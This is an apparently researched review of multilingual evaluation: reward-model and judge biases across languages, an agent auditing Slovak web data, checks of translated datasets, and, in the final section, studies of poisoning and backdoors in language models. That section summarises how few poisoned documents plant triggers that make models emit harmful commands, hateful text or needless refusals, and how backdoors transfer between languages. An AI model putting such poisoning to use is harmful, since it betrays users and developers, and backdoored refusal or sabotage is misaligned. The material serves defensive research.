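Zhou and colleagues tested how the bonus affects a filter by setting one threshold for all languages at the middle of the scores and counting how many responses passed. With the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B, 23% of the English safety responses passed, compared with 67% of the same responses in Ukrainian. The model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the difference in pass rates.

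One prompt in the test was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The reward model ranked the better response higher in both English and Ukrainian, but the worse response scored below the threshold in English (−4.51) and above it in Ukrainian (3.57).

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 responses, and a gap of 44 percentage points is far too large to be chance. If scores in the two languages followed bell curves of the same width, the gap would correspond to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. A real safety filter would be stricter than one that accepts half of all responses, and a stricter threshold would increase the ratio of the Ukrainian acceptance rate to the English one. Under the same assumption, raising the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations would let through about 1% of the English responses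 and 14% of the Ukrainian ones.

Not every response that passed was harmful, because some of the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the worse response to one of those may be a needless refusal.

Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the most and least accepted languages was 20 points on reasoning and 43 points on the harder chat questions, where it was the largest of the four categories. Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer judges on safety and the harder chat questions, and found gaps of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B.

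They conclude that the bonus does not show up in pairwise accuracy, which they describe as above 90% and stable across languages. The first claim follows from the arithmetic, but their results don't support the second. Only one of the eight main models, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, averaged above 90% on chat and safety. On chat, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, which is close to guessing. A developer who measured accuracy in each language would have caught the problem in Hebrew but probably not in Ukrainian.

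A threshold shared across languages can also be too strict for some of them. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Nogara and colleagues in which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, flagged about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. German has plenty of digital text, so the problem isn't limited to languages with little of it.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

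Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge model with little experience of good Ukrainian applies a lower standard to Ukrainian responses, and so gives ordinary ones higher scores.

To test this, they measured how surprising each response was to the language model underlying each reward model. The measure adds up the surprise at each piece of text *t*, given the prompt *c* and everything before it:

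NLL = −Σ log P(tⱼ | c, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The researchers added up how unpredictable each piece of a response was to the model, so more predictable responses have lower totals. For the model underlying URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average total was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew. The researchers didn't divide by the number of pieces because software splits text in unfamiliar languages into more pieces, so dividing would cancel out most of the difference they wanted to measure.

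Average surprise and average score had a rank correlation of 0.81 across languages when the researchers pooled the four reward models. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest could be due to chance. Other measures of uncertainty gave similar results. For example, the researchers had two prompted judges each assess the same response five times. Scores were higher in languages where a judge's five judgements differed more.

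But uncertainty about the text does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, more surprising responses would also score higher within a single language. They usually did on safety questions, but on hard chat questions three of the four reward models tended to score them lower, and URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B did so in all 23 languages. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and category, knowing the language also improved the prediction of a score after the researchers had accounted for surprise.

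So uncertainty is correlated with the bonus, but nobody has shown that it causes the bonus. A stronger test would be to train a reward model's underlying language model on much more Ukrainian, repeat the reward training, and see whether the Ukrainian scores fall.

### Thresholds for each language

A developer could set a separate threshold for each language. Zhou and colleagues did the equivalent by shifting each language's scores so that their average matched the overall average. The gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average. They also report that this removed all variation in average scores between languages, but that is true by construction.

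The remaining 11.6 points may not indicate failure either. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the variation in corrected scores to particular combinations of response and language. With 100 responses in each of 23 languages, this variation alone would produce a gap of roughly 12 points between the highest and lowest acceptance rates, even if the judge favoured no language overall. The gap would probably shrink in a larger test, but the scores of individual responses would still be inaccurate.

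Correcting the average also leaves differences in spread. The standard deviation of the corrected scores was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold ten points above the average would let through 4.6% of the English responses and 1.7% of the Persian ones.

The correction is harder to apply to real training data than to a benchmark. The researchers knew that the content was the same in every language, so any difference in average scores had to come from the language or the translation. But a developer's Hausa responses may really be worse than the English ones, and setting thresholds so that the same share passes in both languages would then let bad Hausa responses through. To calibrate properly, the developer needs either faithful translations of the same content or responses that Hausa speakers have already graded.

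Language-specific thresholds also depend on software that identifies the language, and this software is error-prone for small languages and mixed text. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi safety content inside an English frame, and a common identification tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Skywork-LLaMA-8B's threshold was −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, so a prompt mislabelled as English could pass with a much lower score. Under the English threshold, 75% of the mixed prompts passed instead of the intended 50%. The researchers don't report how many would have passed under the Hindi threshold, so part of the increase may come from the English frame.

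### Comparisons with native speakers

The tests described so far relied on translated labels or on consistency. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with the preferences and ties that native or near-native annotators recorded.

The table shows the share of ties in the human labels, how often the best judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed with those labels, and the average macro-F1 of all 12 judges. Macro-F1 weights performance on the three verdicts equally, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

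| Language | Human ties | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same verdict | Gemini 2.5 Pro, macro-F1 | All 12 judges, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 59% | 43 | 32 |
| French | 59% | 64% | 42 | 36 |
| Urdu | 52% | 68% | 54 | 44 |
| Norwegian | 52% | 66% | 44 | 35 |
| Spanish | 49% | 69% | 48 | 37 |
| Yoruba | 35% | 73% | 50 | 31 |
| Hindi | 29% | 83% | 66 | 52 |

The judges agreed with people more closely in Hindi and Urdu than in English, which came second to last. Agreement therefore doesn't simply decline as the amount of text in a language falls.

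The judges agreed with annotators more often in Hindi than in English, but this doesn't mean that they understand Hindi better. They declared ties much less often than people did, so they were more likely to match the annotators in a language with few ties. The share of ties almost perfectly predicts Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rate, so the comparison partly measures how readily the annotators declared ties. The English responses also came mostly from older models.

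Yoruba has the lowest average because the weakest judges rarely returned a usable verdict in it. Phi-4-mini did so only 1.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 12.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other judges had a higher macro-F1 in Yoruba than in English, so the average is of little use to a developer choosing a judge for Yoruba.

A judge can also score well overall and still fail on one criterion. GPT-4o mini and two large Llama models matched the Yoruba annotators on safety only 6% of the time, because they almost always chose a winner where the annotators saw a tie. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn safety differences that the annotators did not see.

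*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covered far more languages. In each of 47 language varieties, at least three native speakers graded each pair of responses from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local culture and accuracy about local matters. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle graded scales. This makes *MENLO*'s human grades a firmer standard than those in PRIMEAPE, which has only one label per pair.

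Eight judges graded the same responses, and the researchers used the grades to determine which response each judge preferred or whether it rated them equally. When judges saw one response at a time, they matched the human preference in 37% to 45% of cases. When they saw both responses and graded each, they matched it in 50% to 59% of cases, with GPT-4.1 improving from 42% to 59%. The second response gives the judge a comparison, which helped more than showing it three graded examples. A developer who wants to score single responses might therefore do better to show the judge a second response as well.

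### What a developer can check without reading the language

An easy test of a judge is to swap the order of the two responses, which should not change its verdict. In PRIMEAPE, the judges kept their verdict 65% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B only 31%. When Qwen changed its verdict, it had usually chosen whichever response came first. Judges were more consistent in Urdu and Hindi than in Norwegian and Spanish, so consistency doesn't depend on the amount of text available in a language either.

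A judge that passes the swap test can still be consistently wrong. A second opinion from another model helps less than it seems, because judges make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed.

Developers also can't rely on a judge's explanations alone to catch its wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the responses. When the verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations still clearly supported it and only 2% pointed to the correct one.

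Judges also tend to favour responses from their own model family. GPT-5, for example, preferred GPT-4's responses 11 percentage points more than the choices of people and unrelated judges would predict. This bias is hard to avoid in a small language, where only a few models can write well enough to produce responses or judge them.

### Better judges, several judges or English

Whitehouse and colleagues show that training can improve a judge substantially. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 4 Scout on native speakers' grades. The trained judge outperformed the commercial models in their study and agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the grades came from native speakers of the same 47 varieties, so a developer would still need Hausa speakers to train such a judge for Hausa. A judge trained on a few thousand of their grades could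 then assess much more text than the speakers had graded themselves.

They also used a smaller trained judge to improve a language model. Both human and automated ratings of its responses rose, but the automated ratings rose 0.6 points more. A developer who trained and evaluated a model only with automated judges would have overestimated the progress.

Combining several judges has helped less. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models because it was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it was more consistent than the best of them in only two of ten tests. In PRIMEAPE, a vote among the top five judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Voting protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is worst, but it can't remove errors that the judges share.

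Another option is to translate every response into English and judge the translation. That would put all the scores on one scale and remove any bonus for the original language. But it would also hide some faults, such as scrambled Hausa or the wrong form of "you", and translation errors that changed the meaning would carry over into the judgment. This method might suit a safety filter better than a check on the quality of the writing.

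### Which models and languages researchers have tested

| Study | Judges and reward models | Released | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | About two dozen, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, Aya Expanse 32B, Command R+, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B and Tülu 2 13B | 2023–2024 | 23 |
| Fu and Liu | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B | 2023–2024 | 25 |
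| Whitehouse and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 2024–2025 | 47 varieties |
| Zhou and colleagues | Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, M-Prometheus 14B, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B | 2024–2025 | 23 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen 2.5 72B and 7B, GPT-4o mini, Phi-4-mini | 2024–2025 | 7 |

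The newest of these models date from 2025, and a developer today would use more capable ones, so the error rates may be out of date, particularly for the small models that failed in Yoruba. The language bonus could be more persistent, because training on pairs within one language does not correct it, however capable the model is.

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. All 23 languages in the study by Zhou and colleagues are high-resource or mid-resource in the classification they use. The correlation they found between less text and higher scores comes from languages such as Greek, Hebrew and Ukrainian, so extending it to Hausa is a guess. Scores for Hausa might be even higher, or they might be too erratic to summarize in a single number.

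Doğruöz and colleagues found the same shortage across the field. They searched a large archive of language technology papers up to November 2025 and identified 33 that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Nineteen of these included at least one low-resource language, and 13 did under a stricter definition that excludes languages such as Indonesian and Thai. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

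Twenty-three of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage to justify this, and did not check any of its Nepali verdicts.

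## Automated audits of whole corpora

An automated judge assesses one item at a time, so using it to audit a web corpus means paying to classify every document. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) estimates that classifying 26.5 million Slovak web pages with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, depending on software overhead. The developer would have to pay again for every new crawl, and the labels would not show how the bad pages got past the filters.

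The alternative is to look for defects that many documents share, then write a quick test that selects those documents. If thousands of junk pages sit on one free hosting service, a database query on the host name finds them all. Šuppa and colleagues used an agent (a language model that calls software tools) to search for such defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2.

### How the agent searched

The agent had eleven tools. It could use some of them without limit to count and group documents. These tools used information such as the host name, the crawl date, the confidence of the language identification software, the number of matches with a profanity list, and the labels assigned by three other language identifiers. Other tools returned text, but the agent could read at most 300 documents.

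The researchers told the agent to form a falsifiable hypothesis, look for evidence for and against it in the documents, write a rule that selects the affected documents, and check a sample of those selected. They did not name any type of defect or mention Czech, which is closely related to Slovak and easy to confuse with it.

In its first run, the agent counted 1,408,437 pages on two domains of Google's free Firebase hosting service, read a sample, checked its rule, and saved the rule after reading 162 documents in total. Many site names were finance phrases, such as *akozbohatnut* ("how to get rich"), followed by random letters, and the pages consisted of fragments on unrelated subjects.

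This content farm makes up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. FineWeb2's filters missed it because the software identified the pages as Slovak with high confidence, and no two pages were similar enough to count as duplicates. The stricter thresholds that the researchers tried would not have helped, since 86.6% of the farm's pages would still pass, compared with 52.0% of all other pages.

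### Seven findings

Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different rules. A native speaker then labelled a mix of rule-selected and random documents without seeing their addresses or knowing how each was chosen. A document counted as defective if it was in another language, mixed substantial amounts of Slovak and Czech, or was unusable as text.

| Rule | Share of corpus | Documents labelled | Defective |
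|---|---|---|---|
| On Firebase hosting | 5.32% | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| At least three profanity matches | 0.39% | 19 | 16 (84%) |
| At least three profanity matches, outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| At least six profanity matches | 0.20% | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Host name starts with "slo." | 0.28% | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Three identifiers all say Czech | 0.17% | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Three identifiers all say Czech, outside Firebase | 0.12% | 17 | 9 (53%) |
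| None (random documents) | – | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The researchers counted a rule as supported if at least half its labelled documents were defective, and six of the seven rules passed by that standard. These six cover only three separate problems, because three of them select overlapping sets of adult spam and two select Czech text. The narrower Czech rule passed by a single label. The broader one differs only in including Firebase pages, so content-farm junk on those pages may partly explain its higher defect rate.

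All seven tests together take only 0.7 seconds to run over the whole corpus because they use information that other people's software had already computed for every document.

The labels measure the rules' precision but not their recall, which is the share of defective text they catch. The six supported rules select just under 6% of the corpus. The random sample suggests that about 8% of the corpus is defective, but with only 25 labels the true figure could be as high as 25%, so the rules may have caught most of the defective text or only a small part of it. Planting known defects in the corpus and counting how many the agent finds would give a better estimate of recall. It would also show whether an agent can find small groups of documents, which the current results don't test because the smallest group in the table has 31,795 documents.

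### Simpler sampling did slightly better

Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents at a time, using four simple ways to choose them: random pages, pages with the lowest language confidence, pages where another language identifier disagreed with the Slovak label, and pages from the largest groups of near-duplicates. The model received only the first 400 characters of each document and the accompanying data, and it had no tools.

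The low-confidence sample led to four supported rules for $1.03. Each agent run produced two or three, for more than twice the price. Three of the four samples also led the model to the content farm, which is unsurprising because a random sample of 300 pages would include about 16 from it. Only the agent produced supported rules for the adult spam, but the 300 pages with the most profanity matches all belonged to that group, so sorting by profanity matches would have found it too.

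The agent supplied an exact count for each rule and a check of what it selected. For the other methods, the researchers counted the matches themselves, which takes one database query. A developer who can write such queries might therefore do better starting with the cheap samples.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, found more candidates in a separate run that cost $8.17. The largest new group was 903,273 pages that appeared to be machine-translated Slovak versions of foreign sites. Nobody labelled any of them, so it is unclear how many are bad.

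### What the native speaker contributed

The largest finding depended least on the speaker's labels. A developer who doesn't know Slovak can see the random site names, the thousands of similar hosts and the jump from almost nothing before 2022 to 38.7% of one crawl in 2023, which together are good evidence of a content farm. The speaker judged 5 of the 19 labelled farm pages acceptable, but saw each page alone and without its address, and so could not see the pattern.

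The labels mattered much more for the rule that failed. The agent had described a network of sites with names starting in "slo." that carry fluent health articles, apparently machine-translated from Russian. The page addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters, and the same articles appeared on dozens of sites. But the speaker found 13 of 14 pages usable. "A decent translation" counted as good text under the labelling guidelines, so the agent may have been right about where the articles came from. Without the speaker, a developer might have deleted all 73,835 documents, which contain 3.2% of the corpus's words. A developer who wanted only text written by Slovak speakers might still delete them.

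The benchmark result for the Czech rule was misleading. On a test set of difficult Czech and Slovak sentences, the three identifiers were right 256 of the 257 times that they all chose Czech. But the speaker found only 9 of 17 documents defective under the narrower version of the rule. The benchmark figure leaves out sentences that are valid in both languages, and all three programs can mistake informal Slovak typed without accents for Czech. If the labels are representative, deleting everything this rule selects would remove about 15,000 usable pages, probably including a lot of informal Slovak. The agent had noticed this problem in a pilot run and lowered its estimate of the precision of a similar rule to 50%.

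One speaker did all the labelling, so there is no measure of agreement between labellers. A model then tabulated the evidence and proposed whether to approve each rule, and the speaker adopted its proposals without weighing each one. This makes little difference for rules with enough labels, because the verdict follows from the count. But the tabulation the speaker adopted had lost seven labels. When the researchers later restored them, the low-confidence sample went from tying with the best agent runs to leading them.

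### Languages that models know less well

Šuppa and colleagues ran the agent only on Slovak, which has about five million speakers and a large amount of web text. They call Slovak mid-resource, although *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for fact-checking research, classes it as low-resource. They also ran two general tests that require no reading on samples from eleven other languages. In ten of these, including Amharic, one test found language confidence scores above 1, which should be impossible. This happens because the language identification software adds a tiny constant to its scores.

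Some of the agent's methods would probably carry over to Hausa. Content farms in any language leave traces in host names and crawl dates, and Katz and colleagues used web addresses to find most of the machine-translated Yiddish in mC4. Other methods depend on data that may not exist. The original FineWeb2 release lacks the profanity counts and the results from the extra identifiers, so five of the seven tests could not be run even on its Slovak text.

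The agent also has to understand what it reads. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which models translated texts through a series of languages and back. On series of African and South American languages, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average pass rate of 59.2%, and the next best had 32.0%. Newer models may do better. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares models with human annotators on translation errors and finds particularly low agreement on minor errors and on text in the wrong variety of a language, a problem similar to the confusion between Slovak and Czech. An agent working in Hausa might therefore write plausible rules based on misreadings, and the developer would need more labels from native speakers to catch them.

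### Model-run checks of translated and generated data

Developers also use models to check fine-tuning data that other models have written or translated. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to decide when to use a translation tool. Its training data was mostly English problems translated into other languages, including Hausa. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset in 13 Indian languages. *InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) presents one in Zarma, which more than six million people speak in West Africa, and *LuxIT* (Valline, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) presents one in Luxembourgish.

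| Project | Check by a model or software | Result | Check by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Claude Opus screened 2,289 test items in 16 languages | 98.4% passed | None |
| Chitale and colleagues, translated part | Software compared back-translations with the English originals | Consistently high scores | None |
| Chitale and colleagues, generated part | GPT-4o rated 2,000 items in five languages | Few low ratings | The same 2,000 items |
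| Keita and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash checked 50,000 Zarma drafts | 85.8% accepted | Only the drafts that the model flagged or corrected |
| Valline and colleagues | GPT-5-mini scored 245,624 pairs | 92.6% kept | 100 pairs |

The 98.4% in the first row is closer to the share of test items without an obvious fault than to the share of training data that was correctly translated. Claude Opus saw test items, not the 273,000 training examples. It checked whether each item was in the right language, whether its label had the right format, and whether the English original related to the translation. The invented Hausa advice about the feverish baby would still relate to its English original if a translator had dropped *kada* and reversed its meaning.

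The training examples went through a stricter filter. One model translated each example back into English, and another compared the result with the original, looking for errors such as changed numbers or lost information. But a close match is weak evidence that any single sentence was translated well, as research reviewed in *INVAR-Agri* (2026) also found. Jayarao and colleagues did their own spot-checks and acknowledge that Claude cannot replace native speakers.

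Back-translation can also miss text in the wrong language. When Chitale and colleagues asked a model for Assamese, it often wrote Bengali, a related language with far more text. Good Bengali translates back into good English, so only a separate language check reveals the mistake. In the tasks that required translating out of English, their language check removed a larger share of items for Assamese than for any other language.

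In the Zarma project, native speakers read only the drafts that a model had flagged. The model had a grammar guide, glossaries and 3,000 clean sentences to consult, and it raised no false alarms in a trial on 300 sentences. In real use, however, the speakers found nothing wrong with 1,978 of the 2,535 drafts it had "corrected". They confirmed faults in 5,120 drafts altogether and never saw the 42,902 that the model had accepted.

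Native speakers also read 300 unfiltered drafts in each of two other West African languages, which allows a rough estimate of what the automated check missed. They found faults in 28% of the Bambara drafts and 18% of the Fulfulde ones. If the Zarma drafts had faults at similar rates, between 9,000 and 14,000 of the 50,000 were faulty, and roughly 4,000 to 9,000 of those went into the dataset unread. Most of the faults would be problems of fluency. Keita and colleagues say that neither the model nor the speakers focused on whether the answers were true.

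In the Luxembourgish project, three native speakers read a random sample that included pairs the judge had accepted. By majority vote they would have kept 69%, far fewer than the judge's 92.6%. Their knowledge of the language probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because their average score was close to the judge's for language quality, higher for factual accuracy and much lower for helpfulness. But the judge's language-quality score matched the speakers' majority score on only 57% of the pairs, little better than chance (a kappa of 0.12), and the speakers did not agree much with one another (0.24).

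A dataset that passes a model's audit may be no more useful for training than unfiltered data. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, generated labelled news and sentiment examples in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, chose sets of 64 by five methods, and trained a small classifier on each set. A judge model accepted 90% of the labels in the set it rated highest and 77% in the unfiltered set, but the two classifiers performed about equally badly. Across the methods, the average rank correlation between the judge's verdicts and the classifiers' scores was 0.04. The evidence is weak, because the classifiers learned almost nothing in three of the eight combinations of task and language. No speaker of these languages read the examples, so the judge may have been wrong about the labels, or correct labels may not have helped.

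Agents can also test the data's usefulness more directly by training a model on it. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes agents that choose training examples, train a model on them, look at its benchmark scores and revise their choices. On a dataset of images and text, every agent did better than random selection. This works without anyone reading the data, but it requires a trustworthy benchmark, which many small languages lack.

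## Training experiments with hostile or flawed data in one language

A model's benchmark scores can reveal that its training data is poor, but they are a weak test for planted examples, because an attacker wants the model to behave normally until a particular cue appears. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a web corpus with 0.1% poisoned text. After pre-training, the models' average benchmark scores were within one point of those of models trained on clean data. After further training, the poisoned models produced a harmful computer command when the cue appeared and almost never otherwise.

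In experiments like this, researchers poison the training data themselves, train a model on it and measure the success rate, which is how often the model misbehaves when a test prompt contains the cue. These experiments show what poisoned data can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone has tried to poison the text of a small language.

### Junk and poison

Accidental junk does damage in proportion to how much of it there is, though not in simple proportion. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of pre-training data and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

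Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. If *a* were 1.5, for example, cutting the junk to a tenth would cut the damage to about a thirtieth. A language that makes up 0.01% of a corpus can add no more than 0.01% junk even if every line is bad, so it should barely affect the model as a whole. The model would still be much worse for speakers of that language, because it had no other text to learn the language from.

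A few hundred examples can be enough to create a backdoor, and it doesn't need to lower average quality. But an unread language becomes a weak point for the whole model only if outsiders can get text into the training data, reviewers miss it, and the model learns the behaviour and keeps it through later training. The behaviour must also appear in other languages, or the harm is limited to speakers of the poisoned one.

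*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open pre-training corpus, so the attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. If Wikipedia supplied half of the text in a small language and the 6.5% figure still applied, the attacker could alter about 3% of the text in that language.

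Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach because developers commission or choose most of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply some of it, but add that researchers have studied this possibility less.

Reviewers are more likely to miss hostile text in a part of the training data that is already full of errors, and an automated judge that scores text in unfamiliar languages generously may let it through.

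### From Malay and Javanese to English

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested whether poisoned data in a smaller language can affect a larger one. They trained a translation model on English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil, and planted 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs in the Malay–Javanese data, roughly 0.001% of the approximately 99 million pairs in the whole training set. They wanted the model to put a wrong word into translations from Indonesian to English, without altering the Indonesian–English data.

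The attack succeeded in 13% to 20% of the Indonesian–English tests, depending on the kind of poison and whether the researchers trained the model from scratch. It succeeded in 14% to 40% of the tests in Malay–Javanese itself. Adding more poison raised the success rate for translations into Javanese but left it roughly the same in the other directions.

The kind of poison that reached 20% was also the easiest to notice. When the researchers used language identification software to discard the lowest-scoring fifth of the data, they removed about half of this poison. The poison also lowered a standard quality score for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2 in the model trained from scratch, but the other kinds had almost no effect on that score.

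Indonesian and Malay are closely related and share many words, which probably helped the attack. When Wang and colleagues poisoned the Tamil–Javanese data instead, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in that pair and 62% of the time in translations from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never succeeded in translations from English into Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so the poisoned patterns did not appear in text from the other languages.

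The researchers used Malay–Javanese as a stand-in for very low-resource language pairs because training data for smaller pairs is hard to obtain. They acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not itself a very low-resource pair.

### Transfer between languages in chat models

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied general language models rather than translation programs. They fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. They poisoned 1,000 examples in one language, or 1.7% of the total, so that the model would write a hateful sentence, refuse a reasonable request or promote a brand.

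For the hateful sentence, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in the poisoned language. Poisoning a single language affected other languages unevenly. Poisoned Chinese examples, for instance, worked more than half the time in English and Vietnamese. When the researchers poisoned both Portuguese and Vietnamese, the attack's success rate averaged 71% across the 12 languages and exceeded 98% in several, including English and French.

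The effect was larger in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After fine-tuning on poisoned French or Chinese examples, it refused reasonable requests in over 99% of tests on average across the 12 languages.

He and colleagues also report 99% success across 26 languages, including Yoruba. The prompts in that test were still in French or Chinese and only the responses were in other languages, so the result doesn't show that a person writing in Yoruba would set off the backdoor.

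Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, found much less consistent transfer. They fine-tuned three models to rate how toxic a text is, poisoning 3.3% of the training data in one of six languages each time. Their published average success rates are 13.5% for Aya, 18.4% for Llama and 71.6% for Gemma, but these include success in the poisoned language itself, which the table shows separately.

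| Model | Average success in the poisoned language | Average success in the other five | Range in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 1% | 0–12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 11% | 0–53% |
| Gemma 7B | 98% | 66% | 0–100% |

How well a backdoor spread to other languages depended on the language it was planted in as well as the model. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in Spanish worked in English 99% of the time, but one planted in Hindi worked less than 2% of the time in every other language. In Llama, a backdoor planted in Hindi worked in 36% of tests in German and 25% in Portuguese.

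In Beniwal and colleagues' results, Aya's accuracy on clean text in a language was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the researchers had poisoned that language than when they had poisoned a different one. A developer with a good benchmark in the poisoned language might notice such a drop, which is a possible warning sign.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found no transfer between languages. They tried to reproduce He and colleagues' results on two Llama models and a Qwen model, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using English, Chinese and French examples and poisoning either the English or the Chinese ones. The attack's success rate was 0% in all 24 tests in a language whose examples they had not poisoned.

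### Why the results differ

Some of the zero transfer rates that Li and colleagues report are weak evidence about whether backdoors spread between languages, because the backdoor barely worked in the language it was planted in. In the larger Llama model, poisoned English examples worked at most 1% of the time in English. Poisoned Chinese examples worked much better in Chinese, so it is more informative that their backdoor did not spread to English and French.

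Li and colleagues also used fewer poisoned examples than He and colleagues (200 rather than 1,000). They tested only brand promotion, which He and colleagues had already found hard to transfer from a single language in BLOOM. Their results suggest that weak poisoning of small models does not spread to other languages, but they don't show what stronger poisoning of larger models would do.

Li and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can cross languages only if the model has strong multilingual abilities. He and colleagues' results support this. The backdoor spread more in larger versions of BLOOM than in smaller ones, and more in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5. Transfer was generally weakest to languages missing from BLOOM's pre-training. But of the three models Beniwal and colleagues tested, transfer was weakest in Aya Expanse, which was built for multilingual use, so multilingual ability isn't sufficient,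 though it may be necessary.

Clean examples in other languages may also affect whether a backdoor transfers. He and colleagues trained BLOOM on thousands of clean examples in each unpoisoned language, which could have taught it to respond normally in those languages. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the poisoned language alone, so nothing in that data countered the backdoor in other languages. This difference could explain part of GPT-4o's near-perfect transfer, but they did not test it separately.

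All three studies of general language models poisoned training data in languages with plenty of digital text. Beniwal and colleagues leave low-resource languages to future work, and He and colleagues call for research on more of them. Extending the results to Hausa is therefore a guess. If a model connects a language only weakly to English, poisoned data in that language may do little to change the model's English output. The greater risk would then be in languages that the model handles well but the developer's staff cannot read, and the number of such languages grows as models improve.

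### Number and share

Souly and colleagues tested whether a large amount of clean text dilutes a small amount of poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a cue. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not.

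The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on both, though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples it took to create a backdoor.

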